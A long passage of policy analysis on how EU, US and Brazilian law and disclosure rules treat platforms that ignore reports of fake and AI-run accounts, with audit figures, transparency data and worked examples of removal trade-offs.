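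Under Article 23, platforms must warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices and, if it continues, temporarily stop processing that person's notices. They must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the person's notices, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the person's intentions. Considering the share protects a researcher who reports 686 accounts and gets a few wrong. But someone who controls 300 fake accounts can send one false notice from each, so that no account appears to send them frequently.

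The same weakness affects the article's rule against repeat offenders. Platforms must temporarily suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but the DSA counts offences by user. An operator can spread 20 fraudulent posts over 20 accounts so that each post appears to come from a different user.

### Do platforms comply?

The largest platforms must have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 large platforms and two search engines. Auditors gave a negative opinion in 43% of reports on the duty to tell senders promptly what the platform decided and how they can challenge it, up from 15% the year before. On the duty to prioritise notices from trusted flaggers, negative opinions rose from none to 23%. Some platforms had no procedure for these notices or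 no technical means of recognising them.

Platforms got better at processing ordinary notices of illegal content, where the share of negative audit opinions fell from 36% to 14%. They got worse at suspending senders of unfounded notices, where the share rose from 15% to a quarter. Some of these changes may reflect which platforms were audited, because the second round included several that auditors hadn't examined before, and there are so few platforms that each one accounts for four or five percentage points.

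The audits also show that checking a platform's procedures does not ensure that it acts on reports. X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation, although its overall opinion was negative because of the European Commission's investigations. Auditors also accepted that every platform enforced its own terms diligently, as Article 14 requires. They based this mostly on controls they had examined under other articles. Later in 2025, X removed only 2.5% of the fake accounts that StratCom's researchers reported.

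The Commission can examine results more directly, but it has been slow to conclude cases. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information and 15 investigations by the end of 2025. Three investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. The Commission imposed the fine on X in December 2025, partly because X's public library of advertisements was missing information.

In October 2025 the Commission said in a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made users take unnecessary steps to report illegal content, and that their complaint systems gave users no way to explain an appeal or attach evidence. The case is unfinished, and Meta could contest the finding. A complaint form that accepts evidence would help people who report networks, but only when they can also point to something illegal.

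Articles 20 to 23 make it slightly harder for platforms to ignore a report and require them to use some human reviewers. They don't give outsiders access to better evidence, and they change little for reports of political networks that break only a platform's own rules.

### A duty to remove by a deadline

The Take It Down Act covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, social media companies and similar platforms have had to offer a way to request removal. They must remove the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law.

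Under the Act, a valid request that goes unread for 48 hours becomes a possible violation, but Meta's system has closed ordinary reports after 48 hours without review, at no cost to the company. The maximum penalty for one violation would pay for about 21,000 reviews at $2.50 each, so even a very small chance of a fine makes the requests worth reading.

If the platform ignores one of these requests, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs the sender to complain through a government website once the 48 hours have passed. A researcher who reports a network on X has no similar way to complain in the United States if X ignores the report.

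Platforms have mostly complied with the part that outsiders can easily check, which is providing a reporting form. Indicator checked 16 services three times in the week before the deadline and found a form at every service except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find or use. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, which a victim may not have. X added an option that mentions the Act by name. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months.

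A platform can provide a form for requests without acting on them. X removed none of the 25 images that Qiwei and colleagues reported through its nudity form. No one appears to have published a similar test since the deadline. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that all the major platforms had set up procedures, but advocates expected to need the courts to make companies implement the law properly.

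Early evidence from less reputable websites is discouraging. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied three forums around the time the House of Representatives passed the bill in April 2025. MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake pornography website, closed within a week of the vote. The researchers used activity in each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake material people would have posted without the vote and the closure. People posted more than that on all three forums, and the researchers found no sign that the forums were removing any of it.

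This study can't show whether the 48-hour rule works, because its data end in September 2025, more than seven months before the rule took effect. It also can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure of MrDeepfakes, whose users may have moved to other sites. Operators of AI-run networks can also move, and a deadline backed by fines affects only companies that expect to be fined for missing it.

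The Act covers an AI-run network only if its accounts post intimate images. It greatly increases the legal risk of ignoring a report, but it works because reports of these images need relatively little evidence. A woman can say that she is in a picture and didn't consent to its publication, which is usually all the platform needs to know. Extending the Act to fake accounts would be difficult because nobody can make an equivalent statement about an account they don't control. Platforms can also find identical copies of a picture automatically by comparing digital fingerprints, but a language model gives each account different text.

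### Liability after notice

Brazil comes closest to making platforms liable for ignoring reports of fake accounts. Its 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, made them liable for most user content only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. The Supreme Court (STF) ruled in June 2025 that this rule protected people too little. ARTIGO 19 (2025), a free-speech organisation, notes that the court acted because Congress hadn't passed a law to regulate platforms.

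Under the new rule, a platform can be liable once someone notifies it of a crime or other unlawful act, even without a court order. The rule also covers "inauthentic or fake" accounts, according to the STF's information sheet *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. The court revised the wording on 17 June 2026. Point 3.1 of the revised text, in Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, applies joint liability to "accounts reported as not authentic". A court bulletin from TRF6 (2026) gives the same wording.

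Under joint liability, a victim can claim the whole loss from the platform instead of having to find the person behind the account. Kenneth Zeran could not do this in the United States.

The platform has a defence if it checked the content carefully and can show reasonable doubt that the content was unlawful. WILMAP's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, a summary from Stanford University's database of such laws, stresses that the court didn't impose strict liability, so a platform isn't automatically responsible for every unlawful post. The defence is the best feature of the ruling because it gives a company that wants to leave a reported account up a reason to examine it first and record what it found. Removing the account without checking it still costs the company less, though, unless wrongful removals also cost it money.

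It's less clear how the defence works for a fake account. Doubt about unlawfulness is a sensible test for a post, but inventing a persona isn't necessarily unlawful. The text doesn't define an inauthentic account or specify whether a platform must pay when an account's only fault is being fake. The liability is for damage, so a claimant would presumably have to prove damage, which would be much easier for a person defrauded by a fake account than for a voter who had argued with one.

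Under a separate rule on automated amplification, the court presumes that the platform is at fault if unlawful content spreads through paid promotion or "artificial mechanisms of inorganic dissemination", even if nobody notified the platform. The 2025 version referred to artificial distribution networks and gave chatbots and robots as examples. The platform can rebut the presumption by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. No other rule discussed here puts the burden of proof on the platform, which holds the login records. The rule applies only to unlawful content, so it doesn't cover a network that praises a candidate within the law.

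For defamation and other offences against someone's honour, the court kept the old rule that a platform becomes liable only if it disobeys a court order. A politician who wants an insulting post removed might therefore report the account as fake instead, because the platform could be liable for ignoring that report. The platform would then have a financial reason to comply, even though the account could belong to a real critic using a pseudonym.

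Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* describes the 2026 changes as refinements that leave the framework intact. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) also requires platforms to publish rules for handling notices, give users due process and make reporting channels available to non-users. It asked Congress to replace its ruling with legislation.

### The 2026 elections in Brazil

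The Supreme Court's ruling leaves election matters to electoral law and the Superior Electoral Court (TSE). Many of the political networks discussed so far would therefore fall under that separate system if they operated during a Brazilian campaign.

The TSE required platforms with more than five million users in Brazil to submit plans for dealing with risks to the October 2026 elections (Sacchitiello, 2026, *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições*). It also agreed with Facebook on channels for reports (TSE, 2026, *Eleições 2026*). Rechmann and Ramalho (2026) warned in *Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos* that the requirement could lead platforms to remove election posts pre-emptively to appear efficient.

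These arrangements didn't prevent a major dispute. In the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), a coalition of parties accused Facebook's Brazilian company of restricting the reach of the coalition's posts and neglecting its duties on several other matters, including a network of profiles reported as inauthentic. The court issued 17 temporary orders, valid until the end of the second round, and threatened a daily fine. Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze, in charge of the case, later found that Facebook had complied only partly and late. He upheld part of the coalition's claim and supported a fine.

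The case shows that a court can intervene during a campaign, much sooner than in an American lawsuit or a dispute under the DSA. But the procedure is fast because it excludes expert examinations and complex technical evidence, and claimants have to bring their proof with them. A volunteer with a list of accounts probably can't do that, though a coalition with several lawyers may be able to.

A ruling against Facebook is also weak evidence of how platforms treated the many reports that never reached a court. Brazil has changed the legal consequences of ignoring a report more than the EU or the United States has, but researchers would need a before-and-after test of fake accounts, like StratCom's, to find out whether platforms now remove more of them.

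### Proposals aimed at bots

In 2018, an early version of California's bot-labelling bill would have required platforms to set up a system for users to report suspected bots, and to respond to those reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people would use the system to get human users labelled as bots or removed. Legislators dropped the requirement. The final law requires some bots to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence a sale or a vote, but it does not require platforms to enforce this.

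A disclosure duty on operators does little against AI-run networks because someone who invents 300 voters won't label them. The authorities would also have to find the operator before they could punish the omission. The dropped provision targeted the companies that hold the evidence, but it encouraged them to treat an accusation as proof.

The FTC is considering a narrower change. In September 2026 it asked for public comment on updating its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, or taking other action against advertising systems that may help such scams spread. New rules could make scam ads less profitable, but they would probably miss most political networks, because their personas don't impersonate anyone and rarely advertise.

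In the UK, the duty to remove foreign interference already covers some networks, and adding a reporting deadline wouldn't help outsiders prove that a foreign power is involved. It would help them more to require platforms to check their own records for a common operator before rejecting a report. This duty could apply to reports that meet some minimum standard, such as naming several accounts and explaining why they seem connected. The platform could still keep the accounts up if it found nothing.

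### Removing every reported account

A simple removal deadline would be much easier to enforce than a duty to investigate. Suppose people report 10,000 accounts, and 70% of them are fake. One law requires the platform to remove every reported account within 48 hours, while another requires it to remove only the accounts it can confirm are fake. As in the earlier detection example, the platform's records link 80% of the fake accounts to a common operator, but also wrongly link 4% of the genuine ones.

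| Rule | Fake accounts removed | Fake accounts left up | Genuine accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported account | 7,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Remove only confirmed accounts | 5,600 | 1,400 | 120 |

Removing everything catches another 1,400 fakes but also suspends 2,880 more genuine users. That is worthwhile only if leaving up a fake account is more than twice as bad as suspending a real person. Leaving up a dormant spam bot clearly isn't that bad, but leaving up an account that is defrauding people might be, although a platform could restrict such an account before suspending it.

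Checking 10,000 reported accounts at five minutes each would take about 830 hours and cost $25,000. To finish within two seven-hour working days, the platform would need around 60 reviewers, and more if it had to investigate connections between accounts properly. If the law fines the platform for every fake account it misses but not for any genuine user it suspends, the platform can avoid both the fines and the cost of review by removing every reported account.

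Such a law would also change who reports and why. Once people learned that a report was enough to remove an account, the share of reports that are correct would fall below 70%. Suppose organised groups reported another 10,000 accounts, all belonging to real people who oppose them. Automatic removal would now suspend 13,000 real people, while the platform that checked its records would suspend 520.

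A deadline could instead apply to the first response. Within 48 hours, the platform would have to examine a sample of the reported accounts. If it found signs of common control, it would have to temporarily reduce the accounts' reach or ask their holders to verify a phone number. It would suspend only the accounts it later confirmed were under common control. Some genuine users would still be harmed, and careful operators would pass the phone check, but most of the 3,000 people in the example would keep their accounts.

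### Free speech and organised reporting

Critics of removal deadlines mainly fear that platforms will stop checking reports before removing content. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Take It Down Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic, because it combines a short deadline and large fines with immunity for good-faith mistakes. She worries that people will use the law against trans people, sex workers who consented to the publication of their images, and political opponents.

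Supporters can reply that a victim of intimate image abuse suffers more from every hour of delay than most users do from a mistaken removal. This is a strong argument for removing images quickly, but it doesn't apply to fake accounts, because a suspension takes away a whole account rather than one post. Acting quickly also helps less when the account is one of hundreds with a couple of dozen followers each.

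Activists and whistleblowers have good reasons to use invented names, but their opponents may report them as inauthentic. If platforms responded by demanding identity documents, a law against fake accounts would expose people who need protection. A platform can find out whether one person runs 300 accounts without knowing who that person is. A good law would therefore require evidence of common control and deception, and would state that a pseudonym alone proves neither.

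Organised false reporting is harder to prevent. Article 23 does little against abusers with many accounts, and X accepted copyright notices sent under the names of invented women even though the notices included a legal declaration. Stricter identification would stop some abuse but would discourage honest reporters, who may fear retaliation from the network they expose. One compromise is to accept anonymous reports as tips but require a verified sender before a report triggers a legal duty.

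Any such duty also depends on who enforces it. Pfefferkorn expects the FTC to treat platforms close to the US administration, particularly X, more leniently than others, and Indicator notes that President Trump told Congress he would use the Take It Down Act himself. An agency answerable to the president would find it awkward to demand action against accounts like those Alethea found, which praised members of the administration. It might be much keener to act against a network that opposed the administration. Letting reporters appeal to an independent body, as the DSA does, reduces the risk of partisan enforcement, though the body's decisions would have to bind the platform to make much difference.

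## Laws and proposals on publishing results and sharing evidence

A law can require a platform to publish its results or share its evidence and still let the platform decide what to do about a report. The EU has the most developed rules of this kind. The public can learn a fair amount from them about how platforms handle notices of illegal content, but very little about how they handle reports of fake accounts. People who report fake accounts usually allege only a breach of the platform's own rules.

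### What platforms must publish

The DSA requires platforms to publish transparency reports, but at first each company chose its own format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which the largest platforms first used for the second half of 2025. They published those reports in February 2026 and the next ones in August, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

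For each type of illegal content, a platform must report how many notices it received, how many items the notices covered, how many measures it took and the median time it needed to act. It must count trusted flaggers' notices separately. "Inauthentic accounts" is a separate category under scams and fraud.

These figures cover only formal notices of illegal content under Article 16. Platforms using the template record any other measure as their "own initiative", unless it followed an official order. So if someone reports 300 fake accounts through the ordinary menu and the platform suspends them, the suspensions count as the platform's own initiative. If the platform ignores the report, the report doesn't appear in the figures. The template has a separate category for measures that followed purely automated detection. The number of remaining own-initiative measures is only an upper limit on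 how many followed user reports, because it includes measures against accounts that the platform's staff found.

Even for formal notices, the figures can be misleading. A platform may leave refusals out of the median time, so one that acts on ten notices within an hour and takes six weeks to reject another 990 can report a median of an hour or less. It must also count each notice separately, even when several concern the same item. If 100 people report one account and the platform suspends it, the figures may show 100 notices and one measure, an apparent action rate of 1%.

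### What X's older report showed

X's report on April to September 2025, the last in its old format, separated suspensions that followed user reports from those X made on its own initiative. In the 27 EU countries, X used automated means to suspend about 79.9 million accounts for platform manipulation and spam. It suspended 18,812 after user reports, or about 100 a day.

Reports mattered much more under X's policy on misleading and deceptive identities. X suspended 17,297 accounts under that policy after user reports, compared with 59,175 by automated means. It therefore acts on far more reports of fake identities than the four posts it removed under the same policy would suggest. But X didn't publish how many accounts users had reported, so the share it suspended could be high or very low. The tables also don't show how many of the accounts used a language model.

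The same report gives some idea of how often X suspends the wrong people. Users filed 236,825 appeals against suspensions of all kinds, and X reversed the suspension in 59,054 cases, or 25%. Appeals were also more common when a person had made the decision. For French-language accounts, they amounted to 37% of manual suspensions for spam and 7% of automated ones. Spam bots seldom appeal, so suspensions that follow a report may affect genuine users more often, though reviewers probably also get the harder cases.

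X published enough data on formal notices to estimate how often it refused to act. It received 12,015 notices about negative effects on civic discourse or elections, the category closest to political AI-run networks, and found no violation in about 85% of them, compared with 33% of notices about the protection of minors. The median time to handle the election notices was between one and 12 hours, depending on the country, so X didn't leave them in a long queue. X didn't publish whether it refused notices because the posts were lawful or because the evidence was too weak.

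X's figures in the new format are hard to compare with these. For July to December 2025, X reported taking about 20.9 million measures of all kinds on its own initiative under its rules, about a quarter of the number of spam suspensions in the older report. X may have suspended far fewer accounts, or it may have changed how it counts them.

### Two official records that disagree

Each time platforms restrict content or an account, they must also record the decision in the DSA Transparency Database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first harmonised reports of eight platforms with about 630 million database entries for the same six months. The two sources often give different numbers of measures taken after notices of illegal content, though the numbers should match.

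| Platform | After Article 16 notices: platform's report | After Article 16 notices: EU database | After trusted flagger notices: platform's report | After trusted flagger notices: EU database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 | 1,116 | 809 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 | 476 | 208 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 | 120 | 163 |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 | 84 | 1 |
| X | 388,095 | None | 922 | None |
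| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 407 | 390 |

X submitted about 218,000 entries to the database but didn't specify what kind of notice had led to them. It labelled almost all of them as synthetic media, the category for AI-generated content. It also reported making nearly every decision without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. TikTok never used the synthetic media label, although AI-generated videos are common there. Anyone using the database to compare how platforms handle AI-generated material would be misled.

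Trujillo and colleagues gave X's database entries the lowest possible score, but X's harmonised report tied with Facebook's and Instagram's for the top score. They suspect that separate teams at X produce the entries and the report. If so, the errors would reflect poor coordination more than an attempt to hide something, but outsiders still get unreliable data.

A count of measures can also fail to show a very successful action against a network. Meta removed 26,255 Facebook pages after reports from Debunk.org, a trusted flagger, between April and December 2025. Yet Facebook's report for July to December lists only 1,116 measures after notices from all trusted flaggers. Unless nearly all the removals happened before July, Facebook must count a whole group of pages as one measure or record most of the removals elsewhere.

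The database also omits reports that platforms ignored or rejected, because platforms make an entry only when they restrict something.

### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation covers fake accounts even when their posts are legal. It began as a voluntary agreement and became part of the DSA framework in July 2025. Commitment 14, as reproduced in Democracy Reporting International's entry under the Code, requires signatories to have policies against practices including fake accounts, bot-driven amplification and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The signatories also promise to agree on what these practices are. The commitment doesn't give people who report a network a right to an answer.

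Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok take part in the Code, along with fact-checkers and research organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026). X left the Code's predecessor in 2023, so the Code does not cover the platform where outsiders have found most of the known AI-run networks.

The signatories published their first reports under the new arrangement on 24 March 2026. The reports cover the second half of 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced signatories' first reports under Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Platforms can choose which measures they accept, and some declined those that would have helped outsiders most. LinkedIn's *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) leaves every box unticked under three of the four commitments on supporting researchers.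 TikTok declined a measure that would have let independent auditors check how well it enforces its policies, as well as its figures on disinformation and advertising.

EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels research group, doubts that a voluntary code can solve problems caused by platforms' business models. It also argues that the Code diverts effort from enforcing the DSA. The criticism is fair, since a company can leave the Code or reject the parts it doesn't like. But the DSA's rules on notices hardly cover lawful political networks, and the Code at least includes specific promises on fake accounts that the annual auditors can check.

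### Access to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. They can ask for public data, such as posts, likes and comments, if they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A national regulator can also grant them vetted researcher status, which allows them to request internal data. Vetted researchers must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge.

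Better public data would make outside reports more convincing. In the earlier detection example, the odds that a flagged account was fake were 2 to 1. Suppose the account's follower list and history also revealed a trait that is ten times as common among fake accounts as among genuine ones, and unrelated to what the detector measures. The odds would rise to 20 to 1, a probability of just over 95%, which would meet Meta's threshold for banning advertisers. Access to ordinary accounts would also let researchers measure how often their method wrongly flags genuine users, which they can't do with only a list of suspects.

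A vetted researcher could use a platform's internal data to answer the main question directly. The researcher could request a random sample of reports about fake accounts, the platform's decision on each, and whether its login records linked the accounts to others. They could then publish the action rate and the share of wrong decisions without naming anyone.

Applying for data under Article 40 wouldn't help much with a network that is active now, because the application has to go through a regulator first. The conditions for access probably also exclude volunteers and companies such as Alethea and CyberCX, which found some of the largest AI-run networks. Article 40 covers research into risks in the EU, so a study of an American election might not qualify.

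Platforms have also resisted sharing data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined X EUR 120 million for breaching transparency obligations* (2025). Pingen (2026) writes in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* that this was the first time the Commission had formally found a company in breach of the DSA. The Commission also objected to gaps in X's advertising library and to its blue checkmark, which anyone, including the operator of an AI-run network, can buy without meaningful identity checks. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes in its summary of the decision that the checkmark makes users easier to deceive.

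X has since taken corrective action, which fixed some problems with data access and left others open, according to an analysis listed in Tech Policy Press' *Content Moderation* in July 2026. The Commission also reached the preliminary view that neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers adequate access to public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

NetLab UFRJ's *LinkedIn*, an assessment by a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reports that LinkedIn did not respond to an application to its research programme. LinkedIn offers the programme in the EU and has no equivalent in Brazil or the UK. Without a response, the laboratory couldn't test whether the programme worked at all, though one unanswered request doesn't prove a pattern.

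### Pressure on researchers

Researchers who criticise a platform also risk being sued. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of collecting data improperly and blamed its work for the loss of tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. The legal costs of such a case could still ruin a small organisation, even if it won.

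Political pressure has had similar effects. The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the groups behind the Election Integrity Partnership, lost much of its staff in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional inquiries accused it of helping the government censor Americans. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included the two directors of HateAid, the German trusted flagger.

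Critics of these groups reasonably worry that an organisation that sends platforms lists of accounts can influence which lawful opinions stay online, especially if it works closely with a government. Publishing the number of reports from such organisations and the platforms' decisions would also help address this concern, because it would show how much influence the organisations have.

This kind of pressure can also distort the action rate. If small groups stop reporting, a larger share of reports will come from well-funded organisations with lawyers and good contacts. Platforms might then act on a higher percentage of reports even though more networks go unreported.

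### What AI developers and platforms share

AI developers can link accounts in a way that outside researchers usually can't. If one ChatGPT account wrote 5,000 comments that later appeared under 300 names on X, that would be much better evidence of a common operator than similar wording. OpenAI could send X the comments, or digital fingerprints of them, without revealing the customer's other conversations. X could then search for matching posts and compare the accounts' login records.

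A match would justify an investigation but not an automatic suspension, because a communications agency may legitimately write posts for several clients. Fingerprints also stop working if the operator edits the text. And no developer sees the prompts when operators run a model on their own computers, as they can with Dolphin, the model the Clemson network switched to.

OpenAI has said in earlier threat reports that it shares such indicators with other companies, but it doesn't routinely publish which accounts it passes on or what the recipients do. X had probably suspended the accounts in the Chinese operation against data centres by the time OpenAI exposed it. If OpenAI had found the operation sooner, X could have used the comments to look for accounts it had missed.

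Meta publishes some of its threat indicators, including the 2023 list that other platforms responded to in very different ways. The European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) calls for stronger cooperation among its signatories against manipulation, but platforms that receive a list don't have to tell the public what they did with it.

A simple rule would fix this by requiring a company that shares a list of accounts to publish the list's date and the number of accounts on it. The recipient would have to publish how many of those accounts it had already suspended, how many it suspended afterwards and how many it left up, so that it couldn't take credit for earlier suspensions. Neither would have to name the accounts.

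### A minimum disclosure

Platforms could settle most of the dispute over ignored reports by publishing four things about accounts reported as fake. The EU template already covers part of this, but only for notices of illegal content.

| What to publish | What the EU template shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate by type of reporter, after 7 and 90 days | Notices and measures, with trusted flaggers separate | Reports under the platform's own rules; separate figures for users, researchers, journalists and companies; fixed deadlines |
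| Reason for refusal | Nothing | Whether the platform found no breach, lacked evidence, rejected the report as abusive or never reviewed it |
| Time taken | Median time to act | Time taken to refuse |
| Reversals on appeal | Complaints about refused notices and about suspended accounts | Separate figures for accounts reported or suspended as fake |

Platforms' reasons for rejecting reports would be especially useful. If a platform never reviewed most of the rejected reports, the likely cause would be too few staff or a low priority. If it reviewed them but lacked evidence, better data access would help. If it concluded that the accounts broke no rule, the problem would be the rules.

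In these figures, platforms should count accounts and networks separately and, where they know, state how many accounts used AI-generated text. They should also report totals for the accounts they found themselves, since outside reports mostly concern accounts that the platforms' detection missed. LinkedIn detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, according to Social Media Today, but the rise alone doesn't show whether inauthentic activity increased or detection improved.

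Smaller companies already publish some of this. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, warns in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that people increasingly use AI to misuse notice systems. It still publishes how many formal notices of illegal content it received, how many led to action, whether the content broke the law or Automattic's own rules, and the median time. Meta has far more resources, so it would have difficulty arguing that such counts are too hard to produce.

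Regulators could use test reports to check the figures. The European Commission already runs a "mystery shopping" exercise on hate speech, which lasts up to six weeks and tests whether platforms review at least half of the notices within 24 hours. Many errors in the latest round apparently occurred because testers used the wrong reporting channel. A similar test for fake accounts would need clear instructions, accounts known to be fake, and a control group of accounts that nobody reports.

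### Would disclosure help manipulators?

Platforms can object that operators would use the published figures to learn how to avoid detection. This is a good reason not to publish login signals or the exact rules that trigger a suspension. But operators already learn a lot by watching which of their accounts survive, and a half-yearly total for "insufficient evidence" would add little.

Detailed replies to individual reporters carry more risk, because an operator could report their own accounts to find out what the platform knows. A platform could limit this by replying with a reason from a short list, such as "no breach found", and giving further details only to verified researchers.

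In the United States, courts can also block a disclosure law. California passed a law in 2022 that required large platforms to report how they handled content such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. X sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in September 2024 that the main reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they forced companies to take a position on controversial categories of speech. California gave up those requirements in a 2025 settlement. A law that required platforms to disclose only how many reports of fake accounts they had received and acted on might be easier to defend, since they wouldn't have to define hate speech or disinformation.

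Publishing an action rate could also encourage platforms to focus on easy removals. If a platform receives 9,000 reports about crude spam bots and 1,000 about AI-run networks, and acts on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, its overall rate is 82%. If it ignored every report about a network, the rate would fall only to 81%. The platform should therefore publish separate rates for single accounts and networks.

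A platform could still improve its action rate for reported networks by suspending everyone on a reported list. Reversals on appeal would reveal some mistakes, but many genuine users never appeal. An independent auditor with access to login records should therefore check a random sample of both suspensions and refusals. If the auditor examined 400 refusals and found that 15% were wrong, the true share would probably be between 11% and 19%. Checking 20 accounts from each of the 400 reports, at five minutes per account, would take about 670 hours, or a little over four months of work for one person.
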